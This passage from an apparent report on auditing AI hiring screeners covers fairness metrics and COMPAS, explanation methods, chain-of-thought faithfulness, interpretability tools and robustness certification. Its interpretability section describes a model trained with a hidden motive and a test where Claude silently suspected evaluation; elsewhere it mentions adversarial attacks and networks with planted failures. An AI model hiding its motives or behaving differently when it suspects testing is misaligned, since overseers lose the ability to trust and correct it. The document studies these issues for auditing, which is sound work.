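Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They ask for three things. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that among people who score 0.7, about 70% turn out to be positive cases. The average score of positive cases should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of negative cases. Call these averages y and x. Calibration implies that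 the scores in a group average out to its base rate:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation holds only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if the groups have equal base rates or the system makes no errors. The same constraint applies to human decision-makers. A perfect system would still fail demographic parity, because it would advance 50% of the men and 25% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.5.

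These theorems came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the maker, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both races. Chouldechova reanalysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and showed that both claims were right. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those rates, and with PPV and FNR equal for both groups, the identity gives a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The real disparity was larger because the tool also missed fewer Black reoffenders.

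The conflict matters more when the base rates are further apart. If 50% of men and 48% of women are qualified, the false positive rates in the screening example would be 20% and 18.5%, a difference few people would object to. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which shows that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

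Base rates also depend on who assigns the labels. If the label "qualified" comes from past recruiters, their bias affects both the base rates and the error rates. Demographic parity doesn't use the label, which is an argument for using this metric in hiring. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to employment but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

### What a fairness certificate has to state

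In the example with base rates of 50% and 25%, the vendor could truthfully make several favourable claims about the software without disclosing that it advances men at twice the rate of women. Because the software satisfies equal opportunity, the vendor could say that qualified men and women have the same chance of being shortlisted. Because it also satisfies predictive parity, the vendor could say that shortlisted men and women are equally likely to be qualified. The vendor could also advertise the software as more accurate for women, since it classifies 90 of 100 women correctly but only 80 of 100 men.

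Gerchick and colleagues list "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that gives the most favourable figures, among the known risks of hiring audits. The vendor can also choose which groups to report, for instance sex but not age, or the score at which the software advances an applicant. A low cut-off that advances nearly everyone pushes the impact ratio towards 1, however biased the ranking is.

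A certificate has to specify the metric, the groups, the data and the threshold, because the words "tested for bias" alone are close to worthless. For example, it might state that version 4.2, with a cut-off score of 70, advanced 650 of 1,300 men and 582 of 1,280 women who applied for sales jobs in 2026. It would also give the impact ratio of 0.91 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.99) and the limit of 0.8 that the assessor set beforehand. Readers can then see each of these choices and disagree with it. Even a cryptographic proof of fairness would cover only the metric written into it.

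### Small groups and missing data

Software can pass separate fairness tests for sex and race but still disadvantage a group defined by both, such as white women. Suppose it advances 30 of 50 white men, 20 of 50 Black men, 20 of 50 white women and 30 of 50 Black women. The rate is 50% for each sex and each race, so the separate tests would show no difference. But the rate for Black men and white women is 40%, two-thirds of the 60% rate for white men and Black women.

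Splitting the data reveals such patterns but leaves fewer people in each group. The impact ratio is especially unreliable with small groups because it compares every group with the one that has the highest rate, which a tiny group can have by luck. If three of four applicants from a rare group advance, every other group is compared with a rate of 75%, and men with a rate of 50% appear to suffer adverse impact.

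Ferrara and colleagues worked out how small a group can be before a test becomes pointless. Their method uses a standard confidence interval when each category in the comparison has at least 30 people. For smaller samples, it uses a Bayesian estimate, which combines the counts with a weak starting assumption and gives wider intervals that better reflect the uncertainty. If software rejects half of all applicants, at least 9 people in a group of 10 must be rejected before the method reports discrimination. If it rejects 90% of applicants, as a screener for a popular job might, the group must contain at least 35 people, and at that size all of them must be rejected. A fair system with that rejection rate would reject all 35 about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), and in a smaller group, everyone could too easily be rejected by chance.

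This protects against false alarms, as intended, but it is less reassuring for a group of 20 people, all of whom the software has rejected. The auditor should report that the data are inconclusive, then combine data from several years or several employers. The EEOC guidelines already allow both when numbers are too small to be reliable.

Auditors often do not know which group each applicant belongs to. Applicants may decline to state their sex or race, and some employers never ask. The first example could also have included 40 applicants of unknown sex, 18 of whom advanced. If those 18 were all men and the 22 rejected were all women, the rates would be 58% and 33%, giving an impact ratio of 0.57. If it was the other way round, women would have the higher rate. Neither extreme is likely, but an audit that drops the 40 people reports 0.80 and ignores the uncertainty they add. Missing data of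 this kind is common in New York's published audits.

An auditor could instead guess people's sex from their first names. Random errors in such guesses make unfairness look smaller than it is. If the guess is wrong for one man in ten and one woman in ten, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8.

US employers may soon hold less of this information. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to scrap the yearly reports that large companies had filed for 60 years on the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Those reports covered employees, not applicants, so nobody could compute a screener's selection rates from them. But a company that no longer has to classify its staff has less reason to ask applicants for the same details.

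### Testing language models

A language model can do the same job as a conventional screener, and if it answers yes or no, every formula above applies. Auditors can also test it with the paired-prompt method, which would be impossible with human applicants. Singapore's Starter Kit calls this a perturbation test.

Suppose a tester takes 500 CVs and gives each one a man's name in one prompt and a woman's name in another. The model recommends both versions of 200 CVs and neither version of 270. It recommends only the male version of 20 and only the female version of 10. The selection rates are therefore 44% for men's names and 42% for women's. Only the 30 CVs with different outcomes provide information about the effect of the name, and the 95% interval for the gap is roughly 0 to 4 points. If the tester had compared CVs from 500 real men and 500 real women, the margin of error would have been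 about 6 points either side instead of 2, because the two sets of CVs would differ in many other ways. Language models can also give different answers to an identical prompt, so the tester should run some CVs twice unchanged. If 6% of recommendations change between identical runs, the 30 differing pairs, which are also 6% of the total, may be mostly noise.

Question sets test for stereotypes more broadly. A typical item describes a man and a woman waiting outside an office and asks which is the secretary. The text does not contain the answer, so the correct response is that there is not enough information, and the tester counts how often the model picks the stereotypical person instead. A model could get full marks by giving the "not enough information" response every time, so good sets also include versions in which the text does contain the answer.

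Both methods are easy to run and repeat, but it is unclear how well they predict a model's behaviour in use. A model that does not guess who the secretary is may still rank CVs unequally, because ranking requires it to choose. Paired prompts are closer to the real task, but they change only the name, while the CVs of real men and women also differ in career breaks, hobbies and choice of words, and a model can react to any of these. A name may suggest age or class as well as sex, so it is hard to tell which of them affected the result. Developers can also train a model on a public question set, deliberately or not.

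Test results are also open to doubt because the model in use may not behave exactly like the one tested. Companies often run models with less precise arithmetic to save money. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) measured how this affects fairness audits. They had two openly available language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters, classify people from public records of income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission. They changed the arithmetic but kept the records, the cut-off and the audit code the same.

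Small changes in arithmetic had small effects. A slightly coarser number format flipped about 40 of the smaller model's 204,204 decisions on each of two graphics processors, and about 22 of those flips were the same on both. No verdict changed in the main tests, but in a version that weighted people to represent the population, one gap rose from 0.04999 to just over 0.05, crossing the 0.05 limit.

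Heavier compression had more effect. When the larger model ran in an 8-bit format, it selected 54% of people in the employment task instead of 45%. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 0.057 to 0.042, so the model passed an audit that it had failed in the more precise format. But it had not become fairer, because it failed demographic parity again when Zhang and Chu made it select the same number of people as the original. The 8-bit format had the same effect as a more generous cut-off, and most audit reports would not mention this setting.

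Whenever a pass or fail verdict changed in the study, the sampling interval had already included the limit, so an auditor who reported the interval would have warned readers that the result was too close to call. No verdict under the four-fifths rule changed. But the study used stand-in tasks, and predicting from census records whether someone has a job is quite different from screening CVs.

The study also shows that a conventional setting can make an audit meaningless. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the smaller model classified 0.094% of people in the employment data as employed, when the true figure was 45%. That is about 70 people out of 75,763, too few to compare several racial groups. Zhang and Chu propose that, before scoring anyone, auditors declare the groups, the tests, and the hardware and number formats they will accept, and then report how much each verdict varies across those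 settings.

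## Testing explainability: what can be measured about an explanation

Explainability is the hardest of the three properties to certify because software that explains decisions nearly always returns a reasonable-looking explanation, whatever model it receives, whereas software that computes selection rates can return a bad result. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several common techniques can produce plausible explanations even for neural networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found activity that seemed to relate to human emotions.

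A buyer learns almost nothing from the fact that a system gives explanations. An assessor has to test whether an explanation is faithful (describes what the model does), whether it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, and whether it helps the reader. A rejected job applicant can easily understand "You lacked experience", but the software may have rejected her for another reason.

### How SHAP and LIME assign credit

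SHAP, one of the libraries in AI Verify, divides a prediction among the model's inputs. It uses a formula from game theory, published in 1953, for sharing the winnings of a team among its members. Suppose the screening software scores applicants for a warehouse job, and one applicant has long experience and a forklift certificate. Her score, in points above the average applicant, depends on what the software knows about her:

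- Neither fact: 0
- Experience only: 10
- Certificate only: 20
- Both: 50

The Shapley formula gives input *i* the credit:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of inputs, v(S) is the score when the software knows only the inputs in the set S, and the sum covers every set that leaves out *i*. With two inputs, each weight is ½:

- Experience: ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (50 − 20) = 20
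- Certificate: ½ × (20 − 0) + ½ × (50 − 10) = 30

The formula averages what an input adds over every order in which the software could receive the facts, and the credits add up to the full 50 points. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that only this division meets three conditions: the credits sum to the prediction, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more.

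The credits are easy to misread because the formula splits the 20-point bonus for having both facts equally between them, but an applicant without one of the facts would lose the whole bonus. If an applicant learns that her experience contributed 20 of her 50 points, she would score 20 without it, not the 30 she might expect.

Most models also cannot score a CV with a blank in it, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other applicants. Suppose another program gives 50 points to experienced applicants and 0 to the rest, and ignores age. Half of the applicants are experienced, all of them over 40, and the rest are younger. An experienced 45-year-old scores 50, which is 25 points above average. If SHAP fills in missing experience from applicants of any age, experience gets all 25 points of credit and age gets none. If it uses only applicants of a similar age, age alone reveals whether someone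 is experienced, and each input gets 12.5 points.

Both calculations are correct. The first describes the program's formula, and the second describes what one can infer about the score from age. But a regulator asking whether age played a part would get opposite answers from two tools both called SHAP. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent of each other, which is rare in CVs.

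*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. It makes many altered copies of a CV, for instance by deleting words, and records the model's score for each. It then fits a weighted sum to these scores, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original, and reports the few words with the largest weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a model that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME revealed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An engineer who saw only the accuracy figure would have trusted the model. However, LIME can fail when a model behaves so irregularly, even among near-copies of one CV, that no simple weighted sum describes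 it faithfully. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing the reader that figure.

### Removing the important inputs

A common way to test faithfulness is to remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. In the warehouse example, SHAP ranks the certificate first. Removing it lowers the score from 50 to 10, while removing experience lowers it only to 20, so the ranking passes this test.

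With more inputs, the tester removes them one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks as most important, and plots the model's output. In this deletion test, a faithful explanation produces a steep early fall. An insertion test starts with a blank input and adds the inputs back in the same order, so a faithful explanation produces a steep early rise. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the areas under the two curves as the usual scores. A low area is good for deletion and a high one for insertion.

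*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) is a good model for reporting such results. The researchers explained forecasts for 30 data series and compared removing inputs in the explanation's order with removing them in random order. The explanations beat random order by an average of 0.217 on deletion and 0.271 on insertion. Because SHAP draws its comparison data at random, the researchers repeated the test with five random seeds, and the deletion gap stayed between 0.216 and 0.263. If the explanations were no better than random, a gap this large would occur less than once in 9,000 tries. Beating random order is a weak test, though, because an explanation that got only the top few inputs right could pass it.

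The result also depends on what replaces the removed input. If the tester replaces an applicant's ten years of experience with zero, the score may fall sharply because having no experience counts against the applicant. Replacing it with the average of six years might barely change the score. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an experiment in which the ranking of six explanation methods changed with the replacement value. It also describes a deeper problem, that removal creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. A model may produce an odd output because the input is strange, and the tester cannot easily separate this from the effect of the lost information. As with a fairness metric, the assessor should choose the replacement value before seeing any results.

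### Repeating and comparing explanations

Stability is easier to measure. A tester makes a change that should not matter, explains the decision again and compares the two explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) did this by replacing exact ages with age bands while keeping the classifier fixed. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the conditions, SHAP's explanation changed considerably while the prediction stayed the same.

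The ranking of inputs by importance hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same. This suggests that a vendor can reasonably tell applicants which factors mattered most, but should not tell them that age lowered their score by exactly 12 points.

Patel also repeated the explanations without changing anything, and LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP. In four of the six conditions, the effect of the age bands on LIME's figures was no larger than its random variation. A tester who skipped the repeats could have mistaken noise for an effect of the bands. Stability alone is also of little value, because a tool that gave inexperience as the reason for every rejection would be perfectly stable even when that reason was wrong.

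Comparing several explanation methods on the same decision is an easy additional check, and it often reveals disagreement. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at work, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree. The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One had seen the same bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

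The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on eight models and four datasets. On a neural network trained with the COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods were compared on patches of the image or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP, compared on patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two other methods, which score pixels, had a correlation of 0.001, so their rankings were practically unrelated.

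Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit-risk study, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ranked them differently. Home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. A lender that gives customers only the main reason for a decision might therefore give a different reason if it switched tools.

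Disagreement between methods does not show which one is wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking for the correct explanation usually makes no sense, because each method answers a slightly different question. Methods that agree can also be wrong, since they may share a faulty assumption. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that SHAP explained different types of model differently, even when the models made the same predictions. Those explanations could all be faithful, because different models can reach the same decision in different ways. A vendor that replaces its model therefore needs new explainability tests, even if no applicant's result changes.

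### Trials with people

None of these tests shows that an explanation helps anyone. To find out, a tester can run a trial in which half of the participants see explanations and everyone tries to predict what the software will decide about new CVs, or to find its mistakes. If people predict correctly half of the time without explanations, and each person makes one prediction, the tester needs 385 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, according to the sample-size formula for comparing selection rates. Asking each person for 20 predictions would reduce the number of people needed, but not twentyfold, because some people are better at the task than others.

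The evidence from trials is mixed. Ribeiro and colleagues found that non-experts using LIME could pick which of two models would work better on real-world data and could improve a bad model by removing misleading words. But Krishna and colleagues cite a study in which supposedly interpretable models left people less able to notice and correct errors, and another in which data scientists misunderstood the tools they used. Developers can also deliberately keep a biased model's explanations from revealing its bias.

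A trial's result applies only to people like the participants. If engineers find more bugs with a SHAP chart, that is not evidence that a rejected applicant can use the same chart to challenge a decision.

### Reasoning that language models write

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. A screener built on such a model could give the recruiter a paragraph explaining its assessment of each applicant, which is much easier to read than a list of credits. However, a model generates its reasoning in the same way as any other text, and the reasons it gives may not be what determined the answer.

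*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three requirements for a model's reasoning. It should be sufficient, meaning that it determines the answer, necessary, meaning that changing it changes the answer, and complete, meaning that it includes everything in the prompt that influenced the answer. Completeness is especially important for detecting discrimination. If a model accepts a CV under a man's name, rejects the same CV under a woman's name and discusses only experience both times, its reasoning is incomplete. An auditor can detect this with the paired prompts used for fairness tests.

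*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers hinted at a wrong answer or reordered the options in a multiple-choice question. These changes influenced the answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them. The paper also describes four tests of whether the reasoning affects the answer.

| Test | What the tester does | Result if the reasoning matters |
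|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Asks for the answer without any reasoning | The answer often changes |
| Inserted errors | Adds a mistake to the reasoning | The answer often changes |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning but keeps its meaning | The answer stays the same |
| Filler | Replaces the reasoning with meaningless text | The answer often changes |

In recent measurements, the share of reasoning steps that affect the answer varied widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and a version of Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, needed 74% to 88% of its steps on five of six tasks but only 24% on medical questions. A visible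 reasoning mode did not guarantee that more steps were necessary. When Grok-4 judged whether a text was positive or negative, only 1.4% of the steps in its reasoning mode were necessary, a smaller share than in its ordinary mode.

*Lie to Me* (2026) cites another study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, although that study used only one kind of misleading hint. Reasoning models seem to have an advantage, but the results for o4-mini show that this advantage may not carry over to a new task, so a vendor would need to test the reasoning on CVs.

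Step removal can also make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. Suppose a model rejects an applicant because she has no driving licence and cannot work the required hours. Either reason would be enough, so removing one would not change the answer, even if the model used both.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a test closer to what an applicant wants to know. The tester changes the facts given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies. If the screener's only stated reason for rejecting an applicant is the lack of a licence, the tester adds a licence to the CV and runs it again. A second rejection shows that the stated reason was false or incomplete. The test needs no access to the model's internals, and an employer could run it on a few hundred real rejections.

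Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Looking inside the model

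Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on a model's own account by studying its activations, the numbers it computes while working. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain models fully, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, though translating activations into text has been more manageable. In December 2026 Lindsey announced a shift towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

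*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one partial tool, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of a language model turns activations into text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful explanations, so the researchers had to check separately whether the text was informative.

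Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests an interpretability tool in an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, which made it do odd things such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The paper reports that an auditor with the tool identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Auditors without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

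This is real progress, but it does little to support a certificate. Suppose half the models sent for audit had a hidden motive and the auditor never raised a false alarm. With a 15% detection rate, a clean result would lower the probability of a hidden motive only from 50% to 46%. A positive finding is more useful because it gives investigators something to check.

The tool can be wrong, so its output must be checked. It once reported that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when the phrase was not there. Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the text, but a false claim about the model's thinking is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, for example, the tool found signs in 16% of cases that Claude suspected it was being tested,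 although Claude never wrote this. The figure for ordinary use was below 1%, which suggests that the tool was not reporting suspicion indiscriminately. Anthropic has used the tool in safety audits of two models before release, but it is too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

Some researchers are more hopeful about a full account. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have a single main job and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, an auditor who knew what every neuron does would still have to work out how billions of connections combined to reject one applicant.

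### Claims a certificate can support

A certificate can name the explanation method and its settings, but it should not say that a system "is explainable", because no test establishes that. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the method and settings, based on choices such as what counts as a missing input and what the method compares each case with. The age example shows why a certificate should include these details.

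It can also report how faithful the explanations proved in tests. For instance, an assessor might state that version 4.2 of the screener explains scores with SHAP, using 500 applicants from 2026 for comparison. The assessor might add that, on 1,000 test CVs, replacing the three inputs ranked most important with typical values changed the score by 31 points on average, against 9 points for three random inputs. Repeated runs gave the same top three inputs for 970 of the CVs. For a screener built on a language model, the assessor could report that correcting the stated reason reversed 460 of 500 rejections, or 92%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. A cryptographic proof that the vendor computed an explanation correctly would not replace these figures, because a correctly computed explanation can still be unfaithful.

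Claims about documentation are the easiest to verify, but they are also the weakest. An assessor can confirm that the vendor has recorded the intended readers, the known failures and the reasons for choosing the model. AI Verify's only explainability check for generative AI is a documentation check.

A vendor with a simple model can offer much more. If the screener adds up points for five qualifications, the vendor can publish the rule, and an applicant can recalculate her own score. As Lundberg and Lee put it, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Complex models are often more accurate, but a buyer who needs explanations should ask how much less accurate the simple rule would be.

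## Testing robustness: measured failure rates and proven bounds

A vendor that calls its screening software robust could mean that its accuracy holds up under ordinary disturbance, such as bad scans or applicants from a new region; that testers tried to make it fail and could not; or that someone has proved it cannot fail within a stated limit. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others; for example, software that stays accurate on bad scans may still be easy to deceive on purpose.

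*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) states that a robustness claim should name the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions and the acceptable result. For the CV screener, a usable claim might be that version 4.2 agrees with an expert panel on at least 80% of CVs when a scanner misreads up to 2% of the characters.

### Ordinary disturbance

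An assessor can test this claim by measuring accuracy on clean CVs, then again after adding scanning errors to them. Using the same CVs both times makes the result more precise, as with paired prompts in fairness tests. Suppose the screener judges 900 of 1,000 clean CVs correctly but only 870 of the versions with errors, with 50 going from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 4.6.

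A new population is harder to test because the assessor needs new people and new correct answers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a network trained on German traffic signs recognised 96.5% of German test images, 88.2% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though the researchers had removed foreign sign types absent from the German data. Testing the network on blurred German images would not have predicted these losses. Similarly, a hospital should ask for the screener's accuracy on applicants for hospital jobs, even if the vendor has measured it on sales staff.

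Language models can react strongly to changes that a person would hardly notice. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which changes to spacing, punctuation and the order of options moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, though the models tested are now old. Changing the names, numbers and phrasing in mathematics problems had a smaller effect, with drops of up to 10%. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) found that random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning shift a model's internal outputs in a systematic direction. Correcting for this shift recovered much of the lost performance without retraining.

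### Deliberate attack

In an attack test, the assessor searches for the change to each input that most degrades the model's output, often with software such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The result is the attack's success rate or the model's accuracy under attack.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness to attack in a way that makes the weakness of such tests easy to see:

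Robustness = 1 − max Risk(a), over all attacks a in the set A

Risk(a) is the expected harm from attack *a*, and A contains every attack the definition allows. An assessor can try only some of them. Adding an attack to the test can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a model's measured robustness can only fall as attacks improve, even if the model doesn't change.

Random tests have less of this problem. If scanning errors cause no failures in 1,000 randomly chosen CVs, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, and it should stay there next month because the scans will be similar. An attacker, however, may use a method next month that nobody has tried yet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that stronger attacks later broke many published defences. The 2026 verification competition included networks with planted failures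 that are hard for standard attack programs to find, so an assessor who ran only those programs could easily have declared the networks safe.

### Randomised smoothing

A proof of robustness has to cover every input change within a set limit, including changes no attacker has thought of. Randomised smoothing does this for classifiers by adding random noise to many copies of the input and taking the most common prediction.

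Take a photograph x and a classifier f. Make many copies of x, add random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and let f classify each copy. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the most common answer. Suppose f gives that answer with probability p, which is greater than one half. Then g gives the same answer for every altered photograph within the radius:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

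Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

To see why this works, suppose an attacker alters the photograph by δ. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the vote cannot change arbitrarily fast. The worst possible f has a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path, with the original answer on one side and a different answer on the other. For a share p of the cloud to lie on the original side, the boundary must be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. The alteration brings the cloud closer to the boundary by |δ|, the size of δ, and the share still on the original side is:

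Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ)

This share stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with the same p keeps at least as large a share, so the proof doesn't depend on how f is built.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. If the attacker changes the input by 0.3, at least 75% of the noisy copies still get the original answer. At 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, so larger changes are not certified.

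Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the assessor estimates a lower bound. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the majority answer and another 100,000 to estimate its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. If 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get that answer, the assessor can use p = 0.9. Even if all 100,000 agree, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example.

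### What the certificate covers and costs

A radius of 0.64 covers changing one pixel value by 163 of the 255 brightness steps, 1,000 values by about 5 steps each, or all 150,528 values in a standard test photograph by less than half a step each. Turning the photograph by a few degrees usually changes the values by far more than the radius allows, so the certificate does not cover it, although a person would see the same object.

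The certificate covers only one photograph, and each new one needs its own calculation. It doesn't show that the classifier's answer is correct, since a wrong answer can be just as stable. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so if a vendor certifies g and then sells the faster f, the certificate doesn't cover f.

Researchers summarise many certificates as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee at the stated radius. Cohen and colleagues measured it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

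| Radius | Noise σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but also hides details that the classifier needs. An ordinary network of the same design classifies about 76% of images correctly. Guarantees at radius 1.0 reduce accuracy on unaltered images by about 19 points, and only 37% of images are both correctly classified and certified at that radius.

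Certifying one image took 110 seconds, so certifying the 500 test images one after another would have taken about 15 hours. Using the smoothed classifier without calculating a radius is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds per answer with 100 copies.

Another approach avoids voting by limiting how much the network's output can change. If the output can never change by more than K times the change in the input, and it is a distance m from the point where the answer flips, then no input change smaller than m/K can flip the answer. This guarantee is certain and takes little computation, but the calculated K for an ordinary deep network is usually so large that the guaranteed radius, m/K, is too small to be useful. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of up to 2 billion parameters in which K is at most 1. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, their largest network had a certified accuracy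 of 22.4%, against 14.2% for an earlier and much smaller design of this type. Its accuracy without an attack was 41.0%. Its certified accuracy and its accuracy without an attack are both well below those for smoothing in 2019, so the extra certainty still comes with a large loss of accuracy.

### Exact verification of small networks

Exact verification examines the network as it is, without noise or voting. The user specifies a range for each input and an output that must not occur. The verifier then either proves that no input in the range produces that output or finds a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network.

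Suppose one part of a small network doubles an applicant's years of experience, another part passes the number on unchanged, and the score is the first result minus the second. The verifier has to show that applicants with four to six years always score at least 3. The first part gives 8 to 12 and the second gives 4 to 6, so a verifier that tracks the two ranges separately can prove only that the score is at least 8 − 6 = 2. It then splits the range at five years. The lower half gives at least 8 − 5 = 3 and the upper half at least 10 − 6 = 4, so the score is always at least 3.

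A large network may need an enormous number of splits. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case quickly as networks grow. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually incomplete. Their proofs are valid, but a network may still be safe when they fail to find a proof.

Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. The 2026 results list 13 tools. One long-standing test uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only 300 neurons each. Some of its properties originally took days to verify, and the competition now allows 116 seconds for each. Another test uses a much larger image network, with 138 million parameters,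 though some of the checks change only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are especially difficult to verify. One benchmark uses two transformers that have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of small images correctly.

Even the best tools can fail to reach a result on networks trained to be easy to verify. For six such image classifiers, the verifier that won the competition left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided after 1,000 seconds each. One of the classifiers labelled 85.4% of images correctly. The verifier proved that 60.3% of images were both correctly labelled and safe from changes of up to 2 brightness steps per pixel value. It could not decide another 14.3%, so the true share is between 60.3% and 74.6%.

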